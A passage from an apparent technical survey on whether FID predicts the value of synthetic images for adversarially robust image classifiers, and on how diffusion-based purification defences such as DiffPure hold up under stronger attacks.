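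The close match between 90% and 90.46% is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence. Judging by the reported difference in their accuracy, the viewers mislabelled more than a tenth of the same photographs before the attack, so perhaps a third of the shortfall in their accuracy has nothing to do with it. The viewers were also only three colleagues, which is a very small sample. The study is much better evidence that some attacked images are invalid than that the limit is exactly 90%.

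Even if the limit is right, reaching it by scale alone is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with perfect synthetic data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading processors.

### Results since 2024

As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10. The entry below it, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its features. MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack (75.28%), but an attack adapted to the added operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks by the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. All top ten entries rely on networks trained with at least 20 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' network from 2023 was still first, with 42.66%.

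Wu and colleagues report a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 74.97% under AutoAttack. RobustBench had not listed their network by April 2026, so this is their own measurement. They trained it on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues generated, so FID was identical, but robust accuracy was 4.28 points higher. Much of the gain came from training for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000. With 2,000 epochs, a smaller vision transformer reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' WideResNet.

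*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, attack success rates were 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Attacks succeeded least often (10.3%) against DINOv2, which was trained on a carefully selected collection of images. They succeeded slightly more often against two models trained on about 155 times as many images.

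This supports the idea that the quality of training images can matter more than their number, but it is weak evidence about FID. Zimmerli and colleagues did not measure FID or use it to predict robustness. Their attacks included geometric masks, style changes and common corruptions, none of them confined to a norm ball or computed from the network's gradients. The models also differed in architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

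### Are the synthetic images too similar to the test images?

A generator that imitates CIFAR-10 well and produces hundreds of millions of images will sometimes produce one that closely resembles a test image. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this inflates robust accuracy, because networks in effect train on near-copies of test images. They compared images by their features and found that the large synthetic sets resemble the test images more closely than the real training set does. Test images with the closest synthetic matches also benefited most from the synthetic data. Training on only the most similar 1% of synthetic images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

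If they are right, low FID appears to help partly because the synthetic images come close to particular test images. A generator with a low FID would produce more near-copies of test images than one with a high FID, and training on them would raise robust accuracy on the test set without making the classifier equally robust on new photographs.

The similarity does not mean that the test set leaked, because Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 generator learned only from the training images. A generator that has learned the distribution well should also produce images close to new photographs, and the robustness would then carry over to them. Selecting the 1% of images most similar to the test set, however, does use the test set. That experiment can show which images are most useful for this test, but not that the full training set gave an unfair advantage.

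The 1% result may also be less surprising than it sounds. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 500,000 images gave 62.76%, and 50 million, a hundred times as many, gave only 64.53%. The informative comparison is between the most similar 1% and a random 1%. Testing the same networks on newly collected photographs would be a more direct check, because neither the generators nor the researchers could have adapted to them.

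## Why does FID misrank generators as sources of training images?

FID can misrank generators because it does not use labels, scores copies of the training images well, and compares features instead of the pixels that an attacker changes. Wang and colleagues found a close link between FID and robust accuracy, but mostly by running one generator, EDM, with more or fewer steps. The link is less reliable across different kinds of generator.

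### Seven generators on CIFAR-10

Sehwag and colleagues made a million images with each of seven generators that imitate CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a small classifier with 11 million parameters, on each set without any real images, and measured its robust accuracy on the real test images. They also trained a ResNet-18 on each set in the standard way and measured its clean accuracy. DDPM is a diffusion model and the other six generators are GANs. The last column gives ARC, the researchers' alternative to FID, for which lower is also better.

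| Generator | Source of labels | FID | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, standard training | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | classifier | 3.17 | 53.1% | 94.8% | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | requested class | 2.92 | 45.0% | 91.2% | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | classifier | 12.96 | 43.5% | 92.3% | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | classifier | 11.26 | 39.6% | 92.7% | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | requested class | 4.30 | 33.7% | 87.4% | 1.30 |
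| NDA | requested class | 12.61 | 33.4% | 84.9% | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | requested class | 4.61 | 32.4% | 86.7% | 1.55 |

StyleGAN has the lowest FID, but training on DDPM's images gives a robust accuracy 8.1 points higher than training on StyleGAN's. WGAN-ALP has the highest FID but ranks third in robust accuracy, 11 points ahead of DiffBigGAN, whose FID is about a third as large. The 50,000 real training images give a robust accuracy of 48.7%.

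The rank correlation between low FID and high robust accuracy is 0.43, where 1 would mean that FID ranks the generators perfectly. With seven generators, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The table therefore shows that FID can badly misrank particular pairs, but it includes too few generators to establish how strong the relationship is in general.

Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, so it might extract features poorly from CIFAR-10 images. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by computing the Fréchet distance with LaNet, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The ranking got worse, with a correlation of −0.14. NDA moved up from sixth place to third, although its images are the second-worst for robustness.

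FID was also a poor predictor of clean accuracy after standard training, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Clean accuracy varied by only 10 points between generators, while robust accuracy varied by 21, so the choice of generator matters more in adversarial training.

DDPM also did better than StyleGAN when Sehwag and colleagues added synthetic images to the real ones and used a larger network. Robust accuracy was 53.1% with real images alone, 52.5% with StyleGAN images added and 60.6% with DDPM images added. On CelebA and a reduced ImageNet, DDPM beat a GAN by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, so the large gap may be specific to CIFAR-10.

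### How much do labels explain?

Three of the seven generators, DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN, produce images without labels, so Sehwag and colleagues labeled the images with LaNet. The other four generate an image of a requested class, and that class serves as the label. The three generators with LaNet's labels came first, third and fourth.

A GAN given the label "cat" may generate an image that looks more like a dog. The label is then wrong, whereas LaNet would label the image a dog. This could explain why WGAN-ALP and E2GAN did so well despite their high FIDs, but Sehwag and colleagues did not relabel the other four sets to check.

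FID ranks generators somewhat better within each group. The rank correlation is 0.8 for the four generators that take a requested class and 0.5 for the three that do not. The groups are too small to prove much, but these results are consistent with the idea that mixing the two groups causes part of FID's failure.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, labelling each generated image with the requested class worked better than using a classifier's label. The two results are compatible if EDM generates the requested class more reliably than these GANs do. The classifier that Wang and colleagues used for labelling was also less accurate than LaNet.

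Gowal and colleagues labelled a million DDPM images with classifiers of different accuracy, which leaves the images and their FID unchanged. They found that better labels gave higher robust accuracy. When the labelling classifier was 74.47% accurate on real test images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy, and a network seven times as large reached 59.83%. In their main experiments, which used a 95.68% accurate classifier, the same networks reached 60.73% and 63.58%.

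These networks therefore lose about three or four points because of poor labels. That is more than the gain from halving FID in the EDM experiments, but far less than the 11-point gap between WGAN-ALP and DiffBigGAN. Labels probably explain only part of that gap.

### Telling real from synthetic under attack

Sehwag and colleagues designed ARC as a proxy for the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is hard to estimate from samples. They trained a discriminator, a network that labels each image as real (1) or synthetic (0).

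An ordinary discriminator is no use for ranking generators, because slight flaws are enough for it to recognise nearly all synthetic images, even those that are otherwise good. A ResNet-18 was right 98.3% of the time for DDPM and at least 99.6% of the time for the other six generators.

The remedy is to attack the discriminator. If a small change to the pixels is enough to make real and synthetic images indistinguishable, the two distributions are close. For a discriminator $\sigma$, real images $D$ and synthetic images $\tilde{D}$, the robust accuracy at radius ε is

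$$\mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\sigma(x')=1\ \text{for all } x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)\right]+\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim\tilde{D}}\left[\sigma(x')=0\ \text{for all } x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)\right]$$

where $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the norm ball around $x$. ARC uses the best possible discriminator at each radius:

$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde{D})=\int_0^\infty\left(\max_\sigma \mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon(\sigma)-\tfrac12\right)d\varepsilon$$

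The paper prints a minimum over discriminators instead of a maximum. This must be a misprint, because a minimum would select the discriminator that is always wrong, and both the text and the proof use the best one.

The integral is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. A discriminator can always reach 50% accuracy by giving the same answer for every image. Suppose every real image is the number 0 and every synthetic image is the number 1. A discriminator with its boundary at 0.5 is perfect as long as the attack radius ε is below 0.5. At larger radii, the attacker can move both numbers to the same point, so no discriminator beats 50%. The area is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

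Sehwag and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde{D})\ \ge\ 4\cdot\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde{D})$$

if each class has the same share of both distributions. In the example, with a single class, both sides equal 1. The proof pairs real with synthetic images of the same class. As with cats and dogs in Bhagoji and colleagues' argument, the attacker can make partners at most 2ε apart coincide, so the discriminator gets one of them wrong. The best robust accuracy therefore exceeds 50% by at most half the share of pairs that are further apart than 2ε. Adding this up over all radii gives a quarter of the average distance between partners.

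As with Gelbrich's inequality for FID, this bound means that a large ARC shows the distributions are far apart, but a small ARC does not show that they are close. ARC also does not use labels, so like FID it would not detect a swap of "cat" and "dog". Its advantage over FID is that it compares pixels under the same kind of attack that the classifier will face.

To calculate ARC, Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a separate ResNet-18 discriminator for each radius ε and measured its accuracy on unseen images. They repeated this three times and combined the results. The size of their ARC values implies that they measured ε in brightness steps. A discriminator that was perfect up to an eighth of a step and guessed beyond that would produce DDPM's ARC of 0.06. For DiffBigGAN's ARC of 1.55, that radius would be about three steps.

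ARC ranked all seven generators correctly by robust accuracy. Only one of the 5,040 possible orders is correct, so this is unlikely to be luck. But the last three generators are within 1.3 points of each other, and another training run could easily reorder them. The test also covers only one data set and one classifier architecture. For clean accuracy after standard training, ARC's rank correlation is 0.82, compared with 0.21 for FID.

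Computing ARC requires a separate adversarial training run for each radius, so training the classifier on each candidate set and testing it directly may take no more effort. This makes ARC less useful as a way to choose a generator than as evidence about why some generators work better.

A robust discriminator can also score individual images. Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM images into ten equal groups by how clearly the discriminator recognised them as synthetic, then trained a classifier on each group plus the real images. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between the groups, although all the synthetic images came from one generator. Choosing the best 10 million of 15 million images gave a smaller gain, raising robust accuracy by about half a point in the ℓ∞ norm compared with a random choice.

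### Blurry images that still help

Gowal and colleagues showed that even very unrealistic images can improve robustness. For each CIFAR-10 class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers, fitted a Gaussian to those numbers and drew 100,000 new images from it. These images are blurry blobs of colour with an FID of 117.62.

Gowal and colleagues mixed these blurry images with real ones in different proportions. Robust accuracy improved when between 50% and 90% of each batch was real, and fell when less than half was. The best mixture, with 80% real images, raised it by 0.93 points, from 54.44% to 55.37%. This gain is small but probably not due to chance, since ten training runs without synthetic images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

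They explain this with four conditions:

1. The classifier that labels the synthetic images is right about every realistic image.
2. The synthetic images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones.
3. The generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies in the norm ball around a realistic one and that the labelling classifier gets wrong.
4. The generator has some chance of producing images in every region where realistic images lie.

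For a network of limited size, accurate labels and a matching distribution together make training on synthetic images as good as training on the real distribution. A network of unlimited size does not need a matching distribution if the other three conditions hold, because it can fit every synthetic image and its norm ball perfectly. If the synthetic images reach every region of realistic images and never carry conflicting labels, the network must also classify the real images correctly.

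FID tests only one of these conditions, the matching distribution, and tests it incompletely. The other conditions concern labels and coverage, and they describe an ideal case with unlimited data and computing power. A Gaussian gives some probability to a wide range of images, but a million samples from it fall in few of the regions where photographs lie. The theory makes the benefit of blurry images less surprising but doesn't predict its size.

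To test the coverage condition, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's output as the real distribution. They trained networks on a mixture of 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images and varied how many of the ten classes this 1% included. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN images rose as they added classes, even though the other 99% stayed equally unrealistic. Larger networks benefited much more. With all ten classes, the largest network was 17.37 points ahead of a ResNet-18. Changing 1% of the images would have little effect on FID.

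### Coverage and copying

Gowal and colleagues then compared four generators with the blurry Gaussian images. For each source, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the real images plus a million images from that source, mixed in the best proportion for that source. One of the generators, VDVAE, is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

To estimate coverage, they took 10,000 images from each source and found the real test image nearest to each one, using Inception features reduced to 100 dimensions. Coverage is the share of test images that were nearest to at least one synthetic image. Even real training images reach only 52.27%, because several of them often have the same nearest test image. The fourth column of the table gives the share of synthetic images whose nearest neighbour was another synthetic image. For a perfect generator, this share would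 be about a third, because the comparison included equal numbers of training, test and synthetic images.

| Source of images | FID | Coverage of test images | Nearest neighbour is synthetic | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for each class | 117.62 | 12.24% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.76% | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.06% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.29% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
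| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.10% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

FID ranks the generators much better here than in the comparison of seven generators. It reverses only the top two, for a rank correlation of 0.9. But differences in FID poorly predict the size of the gains in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rises by 0.6 points from the Gaussian to BigGAN, although FID falls by more than 100. It rises by 2.6 points from StyleGAN2 to DDPM, even though FID rises slightly.

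Coverage ranks all five generators correctly, but it is a weak explanation for DDPM's lead over StyleGAN2 because their coverage differs by less than one percentage point. Gowal and colleagues themselves warn that distances in Inception features are inaccurate. *Position* (2025) tests existing measures of realism and variety on a set of cases and concludes that none is fully reliable, so coverage is no safer than FID as a sole criterion.

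Copying is a clearer example of how images can have a good FID but add little to training. Mixup, a standard way to enlarge a training set, blends pairs of training images. The blends have an FID of 7.71, better than BigGAN's 13.78, but 90.34% of them are closest to an image in the training set. According to Gowal and colleagues, earlier work found that mixup does not improve robust accuracy more than simple cropping and flipping do.

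Generated images can also be too easy to classify. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images alone and tested them on both real images and new synthetic ones. The network trained on BigGAN images reached 43.34% robust accuracy on real images, 51.61 points lower than on new BigGAN images, so it must have classified nearly 95% of the attacked BigGAN images correctly. The network trained on DDPM images reached 58.43% on real images, only 5.74 points lower than on new DDPM images. Gowal and colleagues suspect that BigGAN's images vary too little. They had also kept only the fifth of BigGAN's images on which a classifier was most confident, which probably made the set even easier.

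### Standard training on ImageNet

Low FID is also a poor guide to clean accuracy on ImageNet. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every ImageNet training image with a synthetic one of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 without attacks, and tested it on real photographs. They compared BigGAN-deep, a GAN with a low FID, with two other kinds of generator: HAM, which builds an image piece by piece, and VQ-VAE-2, which generates a compressed version of an image and expands it.

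| Training images | Size | FID | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | 128 × 128 | 1.61 | 68.82% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 4.22 | 40.64% |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 46.05 | 54.05% |
| real | 256 × 256 | 2.47 | 73.09% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 38.05 | 54.83% |

HAM's FID is eleven times as high as BigGAN-deep's, yet a classifier trained on HAM's images is 13 percentage points more accurate, probably because those images are more varied. HAM and VQ-VAE-2 are trained to assign high probability to the training images, so they are penalised for leaving any out. A GAN such as BigGAN-deep is trained only to produce images that its discriminator classifies as real, so it can leave out much of the variety within a class.

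FID pools all 1,000 classes, so a complete failure in a few of them hardly affects it. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images misclassified every real photograph in four classes, including balloons and spatulas, whereas the classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images had no such class.

Ravuri and Vinyals also varied a setting of BigGAN-deep that trades variety for the quality of individual images. Across the values of this setting, the correlation between FID and clean accuracy was 0.16. If FID were a useful predictor, the correlation would have been strongly negative, since low FID should go with high accuracy. FID therefore also failed to predict accuracy within a single generator. It did not fail this way in the EDM experiments, where using fewer steps made the images worse without deliberately trading quality for variety.

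Newer generators have narrowed the gap to real images. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the text-to-image diffusion model Imagen and reached 69.24% accuracy in the same kind of test. They consider this accuracy a better guide than FID to how useful synthetic images are for training. The test measures usefulness directly, but it requires training a classifier for every generator.

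High clean accuracy after training on synthetic images does not imply much robustness. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers trained on real images with classifiers trained on images from text-to-image models. They attacked both with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

| Real images | Clean | Attacked | Synthetic images | Clean | Attacked |
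|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.12% | 16.71% | SynResNet50 | 42.89% | 1.27% |
| ViT-B | 76.78% | 20.45% | SynViT-B | 50.96% | 5.06% |
| DINOv2 | 84.49% | 18.71% | SynCLR | 80.46% | 6.18% |
| CLIP | 68.27% | 6.31% | SynCLIP | 55.11% | 2.02% |

SynCLR is four points behind DINOv2 on clean images but has a third of DINOv2's accuracy under attack. Singh and colleagues also tested a version of SynViT-B whose training images were generated from full captions instead of class names, which should make the images more varied. With 16 million images, clean accuracy rose from 51% to 60%, but the share of that accuracy left after a single-step attack stayed at 17%.

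None of these networks had adversarial training, and Singh and colleagues did not measure FID, so the comparison cannot show whether a lower FID would have helped. The training method also matters. MAE, which was trained on real images, was only 1.34% accurate under the same attack, lower than SynCLR's accuracy.

### Other tasks and other predictors

FID predicts usefulness well in some applications. *CheXGenBench* (2025) ranked text-to-image models that generate chest X-rays by FID and by how much their images helped other networks. The correlation between the rankings was 0.77 for classifying X-rays and 0.78 for outlining structures in them. But with retinal photographs, Wu and colleagues found that later versions of a GAN had a lower FID and tended to produce worse classifiers.

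FID can also mislead when synthetic images supplement real ones. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) trained networks to map land cover in overhead images. Networks trained only on real images, whose FID to the test images was 2.1, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 76.5. Adding images from a GAN raised FID to 21.3, but the F1 score rose slightly, to 77.6. The GAN images alone had the worst FID and human ratings of all the image sets compared.

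Some changes that make synthetic images more useful for training also raise FID, because they make the images look less like photographs. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) redrew synthetic images in the style of other pictures. Networks trained only on synthetic Tiny-ImageNet images had the highest clean accuracy when 80% of the images were redrawn, with an FID of 28.87, and the highest robustness when all of them were. The study disputes Wang and colleagues' claim that low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy. But it measured robustness to common corruptions, so it does not contradict their results for attacks within a norm ball.

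A simple classifier may predict how useful synthetic images are for training better than any distance between image sets. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) compared several measures of synthetic images with the best F1 score that three networks achieved after training on them. The accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP, DINOv2 or ResNet-18 features correlated with that score at 0.99 to 1.00. In one feature space, the Fréchet distance had a correlation of 0.52, which should have been negative because a larger distance is supposed to mean a lower score. A linear classifier uses labels, which FID doesn't, and its task is similar to the one the networks were scored on. These tests used unattacked images, so they don't show that the same method would predict robust accuracy.

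## Does a generator with low FID protect a classifier at test time?

A low FID does not show that a generator will protect a classifier. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, put one trained diffusion model in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and ran it with fifteen settings. Robust accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 43.0%, and the most robust setting had a worse FID than eleven of the others.

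### How diffusion purification works

The best-known defence of this kind is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model that has learned from clean images, and the classifier behind it needs no retraining. The program first adds random noise to the incoming image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

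Here $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and the classifier labels the result.

A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from pure noise, usually 1,000 steps away from a clean image. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds only 100 steps of noise to an image and then removes it. Liu and Wei found that the added noise moves an image by a Euclidean distance of about 9, or roughly 41 brightness levels per value. This is five times the attacker's limit of 8 levels, so the noise should mask the attack while leaving the object recognisable. As $t^*$ grows, robust accuracy first rises because the noise masks more of the attack, then falls because the noise also erases the object.

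Purification also isn't specific to one kind of attack. Nie and colleagues cite a network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks that was 49.0% accurate under ℓ∞ attack, but only 19.2% under ℓ2 attack and 4.8% under an attack that bends the image. DiffPure's accuracy was 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% in the same three tests. However, later work found that Nie and colleagues' attacks were too weak.

### The argument from distributions

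Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise to attacked and clean images brings their distributions closer together. The KL divergence between the two keeps falling as the noise increases, unless they are already identical.

This theorem covers only the noise-adding half of the method, but denoising cannot undo the gain, because applying the same random procedure to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. A perfect diffusion model would turn noisy clean images back into exactly the clean distribution, so the purified attacked images would be at least as close to the clean distribution as the noisy attacked images were to the noisy clean ones.

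None of this guarantees that the classifier gives the right label. If the program adds so much noise that nothing of the input remains, the two noisy distributions are identical, and the diffusion model produces a fresh random image each time. With DDPM, those images would have an FID of about 3, but because they are unrelated to the input, the classifier would be right 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

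A second theorem limits how far a purified image $\hat{x}$ can be from its clean original $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|\ \le\ \|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C+\gamma\,C_s$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, $C$ depends on the number of pixel values, and $C_s$ limits the strength of the diffusion model's corrections. The right side is never smaller than $\|\delta\|$, so the theorem does not promise that purification brings an image closer to its original. With the usual CIFAR-10 settings, the middle term alone comes to about 13, while an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 moves an image by at most 1.74.

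### FID and robust accuracy in fifteen settings

Liu and Wei directly tested the argument from distributions. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, purified them, and computed the FID between the purified images and the clean ones. Purification lowered FID, as the argument predicts.

They then compared three ways of running the same diffusion model for 10 to 150 steps. The DDPM sampler adds noise at the start and a little more during each denoising step. DDIM adds noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically. The reverse-only method denoises the image without adding the initial noise. The table lists FID and robust accuracy against an attacker who knows all the random draws.

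| Steps | DDPM: FID | Robust accuracy | Reverse-only: FID | Robust accuracy | DDIM: FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.1% | 0.192 | 0.6% | 0.253 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.198 | 1.0% | 0.150 | 3.5% | 0.225 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.154 | 8.6% | 0.161 | 18.5% | 0.179 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.140 | 23.7% | 0.184 | 34.9% | 0.145 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.139 | 35.3% | 0.201 | 43.0% | 0.148 | 15.6% |

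Liu and Wei had few attacked images, so they computed FID with 768 features instead of the usual 2,048. This is partly why their FIDs are so low, and it means the values are not comparable with ordinary FIDs.

With DDPM, lower FID always goes with higher robust accuracy. With the reverse-only method, the relation flips after 20 steps, and robust accuracy climbs from 3.5% to 43.0% while FID gets worse. At 100 steps, DDIM and DDPM have almost the same FID (0.145 and 0.140), but DDPM is more than twice as robust.

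Liu and Wei correctly conclude that FID is not a reliable indicator of robustness. Low FID is still moderately associated with high robust accuracy in their results, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 across all fifteen settings. Much of this correlation comes from settings with too few steps to remove the attack, which do badly on both measures. They tested only one data set, one classifier and one diffusion model.

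Distances in CLIP's features, which respond more to what an image depicts, tracked robust accuracy no better. By this measure, 10 DDPM steps brought attacked images closer to their originals and 150 steps moved them further away, but robust accuracy was far higher with 150 steps.

### Comparing different generators

Liu and Wei used the same generator throughout, so their experiment cannot show whether a better generator would make a better purifier. Nie and colleagues think it would. They attribute the weakness of earlier purifiers partly to the generators used, since GANs can miss some of the variety in the data and energy-based models (which score each image and favour low scores) produced poor images.

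Nie and colleagues compared purifiers on a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. Robust accuracy was 0% with a variational autoencoder and up to 90.63% with a diffusion model. Three defences based on GANs scored 10.80%, 26.37% and 75.00%. The best GAN defence used a second network to find the generator input for each photograph, while the worst searched for it by optimisation. How a defence uses a generator can therefore matter as much as the kind of generator. They did not report FID for this comparison, and they used a type of attack that later turned out to be weak.

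A better generator may also have helped *Purify++* (2023), which credits its results to an improved diffusion model, more efficient simulation of the denoising and better control of randomness. Because all three changed together, the results do not isolate the effect of image quality.

The number of denoising steps gives a cleaner comparison. Using fewer steps usually makes generated images much worse, but *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that it hardly changed DiffPure's robust accuracy with the DDIM sampler, which was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one. With the DDPM sampler, however, cutting the steps from 100 to 5 lowered robust accuracy from 45.83% to 31.25%. A purifier starts from an image that is still mostly visible, so it needs fewer steps than generation from pure noise.

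### Purified images move away from their originals

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from their originals. The attack moved the images by an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08, and purification increased their distance from the originals to 3.64 with DDPM and 2.81 with DDIM. With DDPM, a measure of visible similarity, on which identical images score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

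Random noise of about the same size as the attack gave nearly the same result, with the distance from the original rising from 1.00 to 3.60, so the increase was not specific to attacks. Purification brought images closer to their originals only when the initial change was much larger. With noise of length 16, it reduced the distance from 16 to 9.3.

FID can still fall, because it does not compare each purified image with its original. The diffusion model replaces fine details with other plausible ones, so the purified images as a set resemble clean photographs even though each one has moved further from its original.

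### Why estimates of DiffPure's robustness fell

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Researchers later repeated the test with stronger attacks and measured much lower accuracy.

| Test | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, gradients from the adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack, gradients through a shortened purifier | 63.60% |
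| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, gradients through a shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, gradients through the whole purifier | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | attacker also knows the random draws | 16.8% |

The main difficulty was computing gradients. An attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through up to 100 denoising steps, and storing the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

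In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps so that an ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory. They then tested the resulting images on the full defence. Under PGD, these approximate gradients reduced robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% using the adjoint method.

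They also found that PGD worked much better than AutoAttack here. DiffPure draws new noise on each run, so the gradient varies. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 runs at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Nie and colleagues had also averaged over 20 runs, so EOT alone does not explain the difference.

The drop was much smaller in the ℓ2 norm. At a radius of 0.5, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 81.70% under AutoAttack to 79.45% under Lee and Kim's PGD attack.

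Li and colleagues computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results as needed instead of storing them. When they ran Lee and Kim's attack in their own set-up, DiffPure scored 51.13%, so the full gradient lowered the estimate by about five points. Doubling the number of PGD steps or EOT runs made no difference, which suggests this kind of attack had reached its limit.

DiffPure's robust accuracy of 45.83% is lower than that of a good adversarially trained classifier. Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained a network with the same architecture as DiffPure's classifier, partly on DDPM images, and Nie and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at 65.24%. The two figures come from different attacks, but they suggest that a diffusion model can be more useful as a source of training images than as a filter.

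### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use. This makes the defence deterministic, so the attacker can optimise against the purifier exactly as it will run. A real attacker who learned the random number generator's seed could do the same.

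Liu and colleagues tested whether the initial noise removes the attack by revealing that noise to the attacker. DDPM and DDIM add the same kind of initial noise, so if it provided the protection, revealing it should affect both equally. DDIM lost nearly all its robustness, while DDPM kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence relies mainly on randomness and is often poor at removing attacks. Liu and Wei report that robust accuracy fell to 16.8%.

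In Liu and Wei's version of the test, a classifier with a DDPM purifier had 23.7% robust accuracy when the attacker knew the purifier's random draws. When the attacker didn't know them, robust accuracy was 71.9% against attacks without expectation over transformation (EOT) and 59.3% against attacks with it. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation radius usually used on CIFAR-10, revealing the draws lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. The purifier still gives some protection, since an ordinary classifier without one would be close to 0%.

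The better estimate, 46% or about 20%, depends on what the attacker can know. The 46% figure is more relevant if the purifier draws its noise after the attacker has chosen the image. But it is only an upper bound, because an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may eventually get noise that lets the attack succeed. The 20% figure measures how well the purifier removes an attack without relying on chance.

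### How randomness misleads the attacker

An attack optimised for one set of random draws usually works poorly on another. Liu and Wei found that such attacks left robust accuracy at 77.4%. The changes the attacks made to the same image under different draws were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08.

EOT gives attackers limited help because it searches for a change that works well on average across random draws, while the classifier receives an image purified with a single draw. Liu and Wei compared EOT attacks with attacks given the actual draw and found an average correlation of only 0.17.

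They explain why this matters with a geometric model. A clean image has a particularly damaging direction, and a change fools the classifier only if it moves the image far enough in that direction. Changes of equal size form a sphere, and the successful ones form a cap around the damaging direction. With 3,072 pixel values, a random change typically has less than 2% of its length along that direction, so it almost always misses the cap. An EOT attack does better, but with a correlation of 0.17, most of its allowed change still goes in other directions.

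Liu and Wei tested the cap model on an ordinary classifier with 1,000 images. They started with a random change to each image and gradually rotated that change towards the damaging direction. For most images, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly, as the model predicts. The drop wasn't perfectly sharp, so the model is an approximation.

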